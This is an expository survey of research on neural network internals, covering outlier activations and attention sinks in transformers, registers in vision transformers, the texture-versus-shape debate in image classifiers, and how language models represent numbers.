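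This left the optimiser, Adam, as the most likely cause. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that increases the error fastest. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Ignoring the sign and the learning rate, a gradient of (1, 0) produces a step of (1, 0), of length 1. If the axes are rotated by 45°, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), but Adam's step becomes (1, 1), of length 1.41.

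Plain gradient descent has no such dependence. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it by gradient descent and then undoing the rotation gives the same model as ordinary training, but doing this with Adam gives a different model. This makes Adam a plausible cause, but Elhage and colleagues reached their conclusion mainly by elimination and did not rule out that they had missed another mechanism.

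### The effect on cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two unrelated vectors of 1,000 entries, each drawn at random with mean 0 and variance 1, usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, because the products of their entries largely cancel.

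Now set one coordinate to 100 in both vectors. That coordinate adds 10,000 to the dot product and to each squared length, while the other 999 entries add only about 999 to each squared length:

cosine ≈ 10,000 / (10,000 + 999) ≈ 0.91

The vectors now look nearly identical, though they agree in only one coordinate. Even a shared value of 20 would raise the cosine to 0.29. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Timkey and van Schijndel found this problem in GPT-2. Some coordinates in the model's next-to-last layer reached 3,000, and a few of them dominated several standard measures of similarity.

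Rotating the vectors would spread the outlier over all the coordinates and bring the kurtosis down to 3, but the cosine would still be 0.91 because rotation doesn't change cosines. *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, an online essay, proposes that methods for interpreting networks should give the same result in any coordinate system. Cosine similarity meets this standard for rotations but is still misleading here.

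Subtracting the average vector removes the large shared component that causes the problem, but only if that component is the same for every input. If the large coordinate is 100 in half the vectors and 0 in the other half, subtraction leaves 50 and −50. Unrelated vectors from the same half then have a cosine of about 0.71, and vectors from different halves have a cosine of about −0.71. Also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would reduce this effect but enlarge coordinates that contain mostly noise.

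### Massive activations and attention sinks

The most extreme values occur at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues call a value a *massive activation* if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

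Massive activations are distinct from the outlier coordinates that Dettmers and colleagues described, which are large at many tokens, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other. Using a version of Dettmers and colleagues' definition, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained the massive activations.

Massive activations are closely connected to attention. For each token, an attention head gives a score s to that token and every earlier one. A softmax then converts the scores into weights:

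wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The head adds up information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. Because the weights always sum to 1, the head cannot give every token zero weight, even when none is relevant to it. If five tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.2, and the head adds an average of irrelevant information. If the first token scores 5 instead, it gets 97% of the weight, and the head adds nearly the same vector whatever the other tokens are.

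Tokens that attract attention in this way are called *attention sinks*. In LLaMA2-7B, they are the tokens with massive activations. They contribute almost the same value to the attention output of every token that attends to them, so in effect they add a constant, or "bias term".

### How a large value becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced this process through the Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a particular direction s. An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along that direction. For a vector h, its output in an affected coordinate is approximately

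λ(s · h)²

where λ is very large, so doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output. In the seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can take a similar path, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single coordinate in the input to this feed-forward block controls whether the massive activations appear.

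Later blocks add comparatively little to these coordinates, so the values persist until a block near the end adds values of the opposite sign. Before each block processes a vector, normalisation divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, where vectors have 4,096 coordinates, this reduces typical massive values of 2,557 and −1,507 to about 55 and −33, and an ordinary value of 0.2 in the same vector to 0.004. The normalised vector is therefore almost the same for every token with massive activations, whatever the word. Attention heads can easily learn to give this vector a high score.

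For these tokens, cosine similarity in the residual stream approaches 1, so comparing sentences by their first tokens in these layers would make nearly all of them look alike.

### Whether the outliers do necessary work

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether LLaMA2-7B depends on its massive activations by changing them in the layer where they first appear. Setting four of these values to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity on one test set. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting four values of ordinary size to zero did not hurt its performance.

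However, replacing the massive activations with their averages over many texts left the perplexity at 5.47 and the accuracy at 68.94%. The trained model therefore fails without these large values, but they don't need to vary with the text. Their small variations probably have no meaning.

This experiment does not show whether a transformer has to develop such values. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, so that it had a built-in constant to attend to. The model performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations. Adding an extra token at the start of the text as a sink did not prevent them.

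Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran a larger test, training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing one setting at a time. The "sink ratio" in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
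| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training error counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Adding a second normalisation step greatly reduced the massive activations but left the attention sinks. Computing the training loss only on tokens late in the text removed most of the sinks but increased the largest activation tenfold. Neither phenomenon therefore requires the other. The second result also shows that architecture is not the only cause, since only the training positions had changed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that sinks help a head ignore distant tokens when only nearby ones are useful, which is less important for a model trained only on long contexts.

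*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims a stronger result for a class of "trigger-conditional" tasks. Even if it is correct, a result about softmax attention may not apply to transformers that can turn a head off in another way.

### Gates and other remedies in language models

Large values cause practical problems as well as misleading measurements. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500, which produced infinite values and unusable gradients. Large values also make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits.

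Gated attention is one of the best-tested remedies. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied it in models with up to 15 billion parameters. It multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. When a head has nothing useful to add, these numbers can reduce its output to almost zero, so the head no longer needs a sink.

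In the 15-billion-parameter model, gating reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activations from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761. The gates added 201 million parameters and less than 2% to the running time. The extra parameters do not explain the improvement, because using the same number for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A version with a single gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.792.

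The benefit was largest on long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the length used in the last stage of training, a model with gates scored 79.77 on a long-context test, against 79.50 for a model without them. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the model with gates scored 58.82 and the one without scored 31.65. Sinks therefore seem to do little harm at lengths the model has trained on, but may make it harder to extend the model to longer texts.

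Changes to the optimiser have had less consistent effects. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that varying Adam's settings changed the size of the largest activation but did not eliminate it. The lowest learning rate reduced it from 3,818 to 1,447 but raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8. They also list more radical proposals, such as OrthoAdam, which rotates gradients before Adam rescales them, and "outlier protected" blocks. Elhage and colleagues had already shown, by training rotated models, that a transformer can learn equally well without extreme values along the axes of its residual stream.

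### Background patches and registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually adds a class token, which collects a summary of the whole image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that in many of these networks a few patches have vectors about ten times longer than the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, these long-vector patches made up 2.37% of the total. They occurred mostly in background areas where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

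Linear probes identified a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% for the outliers, suggesting that the outliers had lost information about their own part of the image. Yet the outliers were better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of car models, a probe on one outlier patch reached 85.2% accuracy, against 10.8% for an ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store global information.

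They eliminated the outlier patches by training networks with *registers*, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation. With registers, DINOv2's score on a segmentation task, which requires a label for every pixel, rose from 46.6 to 47.9. A method that finds objects without labels improved much more with DINOv2, from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset, but its score with OpenCLIP, a network trained on images and captions, fell from 38.8 to 37.1. Registers are now a standard component of some designs, such as *ViT-5* (2026), which uses four.

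A register can also be added after training. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than ten units in OpenCLIP cause the outliers. Setting these units to zero lowered the model's image classification accuracy by about 20%. Moving their activity to an extra, untrained token instead kept accuracy at 71.3% and removed the outliers from the image. As in language models, the network depends on the large values, but they don't have to be in a token of the input.

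### What the registers hold

The claim that registers store global information rests largely on probes. In DINOv2, a linear probe on a trained register classified images with 83.1% accuracy. However, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's activity in every layer with a constant, its average over 10,000 images, which removed all information about the individual image. In a network of the same size, accuracy barely changed, from 86.3% to 86.2%. Registers therefore contain information about the image that the network doesn't need for classification, much as BERT carries information about phrase boundaries that it hardly uses to predict words. Other tasks may still depend on the information in registers.

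Attention maps, the images that show which patches the class token attends to, can also look strange for reasons other than long vectors. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated much of the original work and found patches in one version of DINOv2 that attracted a lot of attention even though their vectors weren't unusually long. They also found long vectors in small networks, whereas Darcet and colleagues had seen them only in the larger sizes of DINOv2.

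In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that the long vectors are a symptom of a broader reliance on the background. They measured how often the patch most similar to the network's summary of an image lay inside a box around the labelled object. The figure was 68.4% for a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring pixels first, and 42.7% for a vision transformer. Adding registers removed the long vectors, but the figure fell slightly, to 41.5%.

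They attribute this reliance to attention, which lets any patch exchange information with any other, and to whole-image labels, which give the network no reason to keep information about the object in the object's own patches. When they restricted attention to nearby patches throughout a smaller network, the figure rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

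## Texture and shape in image classifiers

A photograph of a cat contains at least two clues to its label, the outline of the animal and the pattern of its fur. A classifier can label ordinary photographs correctly from either. Most research on which clue networks use concerns convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so the architecture was an obvious possible cause when these networks seemed to classify by texture. These networks are small enough to retrain many times, so researchers could vary the architecture and the data separately.

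### The cue-conflict test

One way to test whether a network can recognize objects by shape is to remove the texture by reducing photographs to silhouettes or edges. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that networks did much worse than people on such images. But the networks had been trained only on photographs, so they may have done worse because the images were unfamiliar.

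The researchers therefore made images that looked more natural but whose shape and texture suggested different categories. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the texture of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures. Both sets came from the same 16 categories, and all four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly. One resulting image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labelled it an Indian elephant.

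People saw each of the 1,280 images for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The score for people and networks is

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

and it ignores answers that match neither. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

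### Retraining on stylised images

To test whether ResNet-50 could classify by shape, Geirhos and colleagues retrained it on a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% with no change to its architecture.

Another of their experiments suggests why ordinary ImageNet produces a different result. They trained a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline. Its top five predictions included the right label for 70.0% of images when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but for only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the stylised version. By this top-five measure, a network can therefore classify most ImageNet photographs correctly without recognising whole shapes.

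Training on stylised images alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, though the network handled most kinds of image distortion better. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7% and increased the score on an object-detection test from 70.7 to 75.1.

### Varying architecture, objective and augmentation

Training on stylised images, an extreme change in the data, can reverse the texture bias, but this does not explain what causes the bias in ordinary training. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause by changing one part of the process at a time.

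They first trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the correct label. One set consisted of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so that the two clues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so these architectures can learn shape. The experiment doesn't show which clue a network would use if both predicted the label. In that situation, the small networks with binary inputs tended to rely on whichever feature was easier.

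The main comparisons used models trained on ordinary ImageNet and then given the cue-conflict test. All figures below are for versions of ResNet-50. The starting values differ slightly because the training set-ups differed.

| Change | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in place of convolution | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| Predicting how far an image has been rotated, in place of its label | 21.9% | 32.3% |
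| Matching altered copies of the same image (SimCLR), in place of predicting its label | 21.9% | 37.0% |
| Predicting the label, with SimCLR's alterations to the images | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Central crops in place of random crops | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Colour distortion, blur, noise and larger crops | 19.5% | 48.7% |
| The same with stronger alterations | 19.5% | 55.2% |
| The same with three times as much training | 19.5% | 62.2% |

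The SimCLR rows show a 15-point increase in shape bias, which comes from the way SimCLR alters its training images rather than from its objective. SimCLR distorts the images' colours and blurs them, and a network trained on labels with the same alterations scored even higher. The objective on its own may have lowered the score slightly.

Altering training images is called *data augmentation*. The standard kind crops each image at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area. A crop that small may contain an animal's fur but not its outline, which makes texture the more reliable clue. Colour distortion, blur and noise make surface details less reliable, which favours shape.

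Architecture had some effect on shape bias. When trained with the same objective, AlexNet had a shape bias roughly 8 to 16 points higher than ResNet-50's, but the two networks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't identify which part of the design is responsible. Replacing convolution with attention tests the role of convolution more directly, and it changed shape bias by only 3 points. Networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%, well within the usual range.

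Hermann and colleagues concluded that the statistics of the training data mattered most. Their most shape-biased network was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet, at 71.1% compared with 76.6%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks classify more by shape when their training images follow a sequence modelled on the development of human vision.

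### What a representation contains and what the output uses

A network that classifies an elephant-skinned cat as an elephant might have lost the cat's shape early in processing, or it might still represent the shape without using it to classify the image. To find out which, Hermann and colleagues froze two networks trained with central crops and fitted linear probes to their layers' activations for the conflict images.

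At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, probes identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%, but the network's answers matched the shape in only 19.3%. In ResNet-50, probes identified the shape in 66.2% of images and the texture in 80.9%, while the network's answers matched the shape in 16.3%. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be correct 6.25% of the time. Both networks carried far more information about shape than their answers reflected. However, the probes had an advantage because they were trained on conflict images, and the comparison with guessing doesn't show how much of this information an untrained network would preserve.

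Shape became harder to decode in the final stages of both networks, which seem to discard some of the shape information. "Texture bias" therefore describes the networks' decisions better than it describes the representations in their middle layers. Elazar and colleagues found the same gap between decodable and used information when they deleted properties from BERT.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives similar evidence for newer networks. The researchers trained probes on natural images to separate objects from their backgrounds. For most of the vision transformers tested, the probes worked nearly as well after the researchers filled object and background with random textures or colours. The probes must therefore have relied on something other than familiar surfaces, but the result does not show whether the networks use the same information to name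 objects.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test does not measure what a network relies on. A network may classify a cue-conflict image by its texture because the texture is more conspicuous, even if it depends on shape in ordinary photographs.

They also object to the test's design. The "texture" in a conflict image often includes colours and pieces of outline. It fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

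Their alternative is to weaken one clue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. They chose 50 images from each of 16 categories and showed them to 20 people, who picked from a list of category names. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that people and networks kept.

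| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer, trained with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

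ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture and nearly three quarters when the finer shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept under the finer shuffle, again without changing the architecture. But EfficientNet remained very sensitive to the shuffle despite modern training, so architecture may still matter.

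The comparison between texture and shape is uneven. When Burgert and colleagues measured their methods with nearly the same settings, the filter left about 52% of an image's texture by their measure, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of its shape. A network might well lose more accuracy if the filter removed more texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes a clue completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

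Part of the dispute is also about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture packed with bottles as a "bottle texture" and accepted that textures can contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues reserve "texture" for repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as shape, so they would classify some of Geirhos and colleagues' textures as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies heavily on small-scale information. Geirhos and colleagues also did not show that convolution makes the texture bias unavoidable, since they had reversed it by retraining.

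Burgert and colleagues add strong evidence that training data influences which features a network uses. They trained ResNet-50 with the same basic procedure on different kinds of images. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied most on texture. Many categories in aerial images, such as fields and residential areas, differ mainly in their surface patterns, so texture is an appropriate cue for telling them apart.

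### The trouble with a ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept many of these criticisms in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, but think that Burgert and colleagues still rely too much on relative scores. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

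This problem affects some of the earlier results. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to predict rotations, its shape bias rose by 10 points, but the share of answers that matched the shape rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. The bias score increased because the share that matched the texture fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The problem affects the result for their strongest augmentation less, because shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

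Kim and colleagues also found that many of the original images are hard to recognise. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, people's agreement was 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes. Kim and colleagues built a new set with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, and scored each clue in separate images. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this set, which is almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the old one. But the result depends on how difficult the two groups of categories are, and the categories were chosen partly so that networks could recognise both. The new test also measures how well a network can use each clue by itself, rather than which one it follows when they conflict.

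### Recognising the arrangement of parts

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues avoid the ratio in another way in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs.

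Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The rise from 22% to 81% may therefore reflect weaker use of texture or better use of local contours, more than an ability to recognise how an object's parts fit together.

Training made a large difference within one type of architecture. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one trained on images with captions (SigLIP) scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same, at 76.4% and 75.0%. Because the second network had a different objective and different data, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

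Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention in a middle block of DINOv2, which had scored 61.1%. Its score fell sharply when patches could attend only to those no more than two steps away, but changed little when they could attend only to more distant ones. Limiting attention to nearby patches disrupted the label-trained transformer less. How much a transformer depends on attention between distant patches therefore seems to vary with its training.

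### Models that combine vision and language

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder processes an image and passes the result to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, ran the cue-conflict test on such models from 2023 and 2024. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, higher than that of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 but well below that of people.

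Prompts that asked about shape or texture moved the score between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The encoder receives only the image, so its output doesn't change with the prompt. That output must therefore contain both clues, and the language model determines which one decides the answer. In the three models that could be examined more closely, nearly all the probability went to a single answer, as if the other clue had disappeared. People can also shift their answers, but only partly. When Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape, their shape bias fell to about 70%.

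*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image classifiers shifted their decisions markedly towards shape on a small cue-conflict set. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in both OpenCLIP, which is trained on captions, and DINOv2, which isn't, so captions cannot be the only cause of this preference.

A model that prefers shape isn't necessarily good at recognising it. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models on matching identical shapes with different textures and orientations. The models, which included the since-superseded Gemini 1.5 Pro, performed well below humans.

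## Numbers learned from strings of digits

Because a language model receives numbers as strings of digits, it can compare them by form as well as by value. For example, 380 is closer in form to 980 than to 379. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models and found that their answers mix the two comparisons.

### Edit distance and numerical distance

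*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It is 1 between 100 and 200, and also between 10 and 100.

For magnitude, Marjieh and colleagues used a logarithmic distance, which depends on the ratio between two numbers and not on the gap between them. It comes from research on people. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes how people compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart and, for a fixed gap, when both are small. The formula is

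d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

with a tiny constant added to each number, because zero has no logarithm. If x is the smaller number, d is simply 1 − x/y. The distance between 10 and 20 is therefore 0.5, while the distance between 510 and 520 is only 0.02.

### How six models judged similarity

Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distance in magnitude and edit distance between the digit strings together explained about 73% of the variance in the ratings, averaged over the models. Magnitude alone explained about 61% and edit distance alone about 21%.

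The separate figures add up to more than 73% because numbers that are close in value often share digits. Among numbers below 500, the two distances have a correlation of 0.27, so edit distance would explain about 7% of the variance even in ratings based purely on magnitude. A fairer estimate of the effect of written form is the roughly 12 percentage points that edit distance adds when the prediction already includes magnitude.

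The question is ambiguous because digits such as 911 can be a name as well as a quantity. The researchers therefore repeated it with each number marked as an integer or a string of text, using programming notation such as int(331) or str(331).

| Prompt | Both distances | Magnitude alone | Edit distance alone | Added by edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 73% | 61% | 21% | 12 points |
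| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% | 8 points |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% | 21 points |

The labels shifted the ratings in the expected directions but did not separate numerical similarity from string similarity. Even when the prompt labeled the numbers as strings, magnitude explained more of the variance in the ratings than edit distance did.

Writing the numbers in base 4, an unfamiliar notation in which 331 becomes 11023, had a larger effect. The share of variance in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings explained by magnitude fell from 78% to 34%, while the share explained by edit distance rose from 11% to 37%. For GPT-4o, magnitude's share fell from 43% to 30% and edit distance's rose from 36% to 43%. The models seem to rely more on the digit string when the value is harder to work out. However, numbers in base 4 run to five digits, too long for a single token in Llama, so the tokenisation changed along with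 the base.

### Both distances inside Llama 3.1 8B

To see whether the mixture was also present inside a model, Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the prompt. One predicted the logarithmic distance between the two numbers in the question, and the other their edit distance. They trained the probes on 9,500 pairs and evaluated them on all 250,000 pairs of numbers below 500.

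The magnitude probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The second figure would be only about 0.24 if the probe's errors were unrelated to edit distance, because the two distances are themselves correlated. The edit-distance probe separated the two less well, with correlations of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with logarithmic distance. The layer therefore contains both kinds of information, in directions that a linear probe can only partly separate. The researchers did not intervene on these directions, so the result doesn't show that the model uses them to produce its ratings.

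### Choosing between test tubes

A model could make wrong decisions if it compares numbers partly by their digits instead of only by their values. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound at a concentration of, say, 331 parts per million, and had to choose the more similar of two test tubes. One contained 231 parts per million, which differs from 331 by one digit but by 100 in value. The right choice was the other tube, at 357 parts per million, because it differs by only 26 in value, even though two of its digits are different.

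| Model | Errors with three digits | Errors with five digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

The other three models fell between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Random guessing would give a 50% error rate, so the smaller Llama's 47% may reflect a failure to compare five-digit numbers at all, as well as a preference for matching digits.

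The similarity ratings predicted these errors poorly. Edit distance explained far more of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings than in Llama 3.1 70B's, yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube. A model can apparently rate the similarity of numbers as strings and still compare them by magnitude when a question requires it.

Conversely, a model can represent magnitudes well but answer questions about them badly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered only 50% to 70% correctly, though linear probes on their hidden states identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

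The encoding of magnitude also depended partly on notation. In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both notations predicted the logarithm of a number almost perfectly (R² above 0.998). When a probe was trained on one notation and tested on the other, R² fell to 0.56 or 0.34, depending on which notation it was trained on.

Outside researchers can't run such probes on the leading closed models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on tasks such as comparing magnitudes and extracting digits, but only through an interface that returns their answers.

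### Separate digits in base 10

Language models' arithmetic errors suggest that they encode numbers digit by digit. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. If a model added quantities with some noise, its typical errors would be near misses such as 831 or 834. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that errors such as 633 and 823 are more likely. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. It was also no better at comparing numbers that differed in the hundreds digit (92% correct) than numbers that differed in the units digit (94%), though a difference in the hundreds digit is much larger.

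They then looked for the digits in the models' activity, using probes that place the ten digits around a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. These probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for other bases were usually less than 20% accurate, and a probe that placed whole numbers on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

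Mistral 7B receives one token per digit, so its digit-wise encoding is unsurprising. But Llama 3 has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so nothing in the tokens for 331 and 231 shows that the numbers share two digits. The model must have learned this from the way people use numbers in text.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses this encoding by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7 should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An intervention on a linear encoding of value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the model probably also stores the number in other ways or passes some of the information to later layers before the layer where Levy and Geva intervened.

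The number of digits also affects representations. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) used RSA to compare the distances between number representations in six models with the logarithmic distances between the numbers. Adding a fixed extra distance to pairs on opposite sides of 10 or 100 improved the match in every layer of the main analysis. The improvement was small at 10 but large at 100. For Llama 3 8B, it averaged 0.319 on a correlation scale at 100, compared with 0.017 at 150, where the number of digits does not change. Llama 3 encodes both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so a change in the number of tokens cannot be the only cause of the improvement at 10.

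### Number embeddings shared across model families

An *embedding* is the vector that a model looks up for a token before any processing. Many components of a language model's number embeddings rise and fall in regular waves as the numbers increase from 0 to 999. A wave with a period of 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with a period of 10 repeats with the last digit. Waves with long periods indicate roughly where a number lies in the range. Networks that learn modular addition use similar waves to place numbers on circles.

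*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of models, RSA scores were higher for numbers than for a random sample of shared word pieces, though some Phi models matched the others less well. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. This perfect agreement is partly a result of the cutoff, since the researchers chose 63 as the largest number at which all the models agreed, but word pieces agreed less well at the same cutoff.

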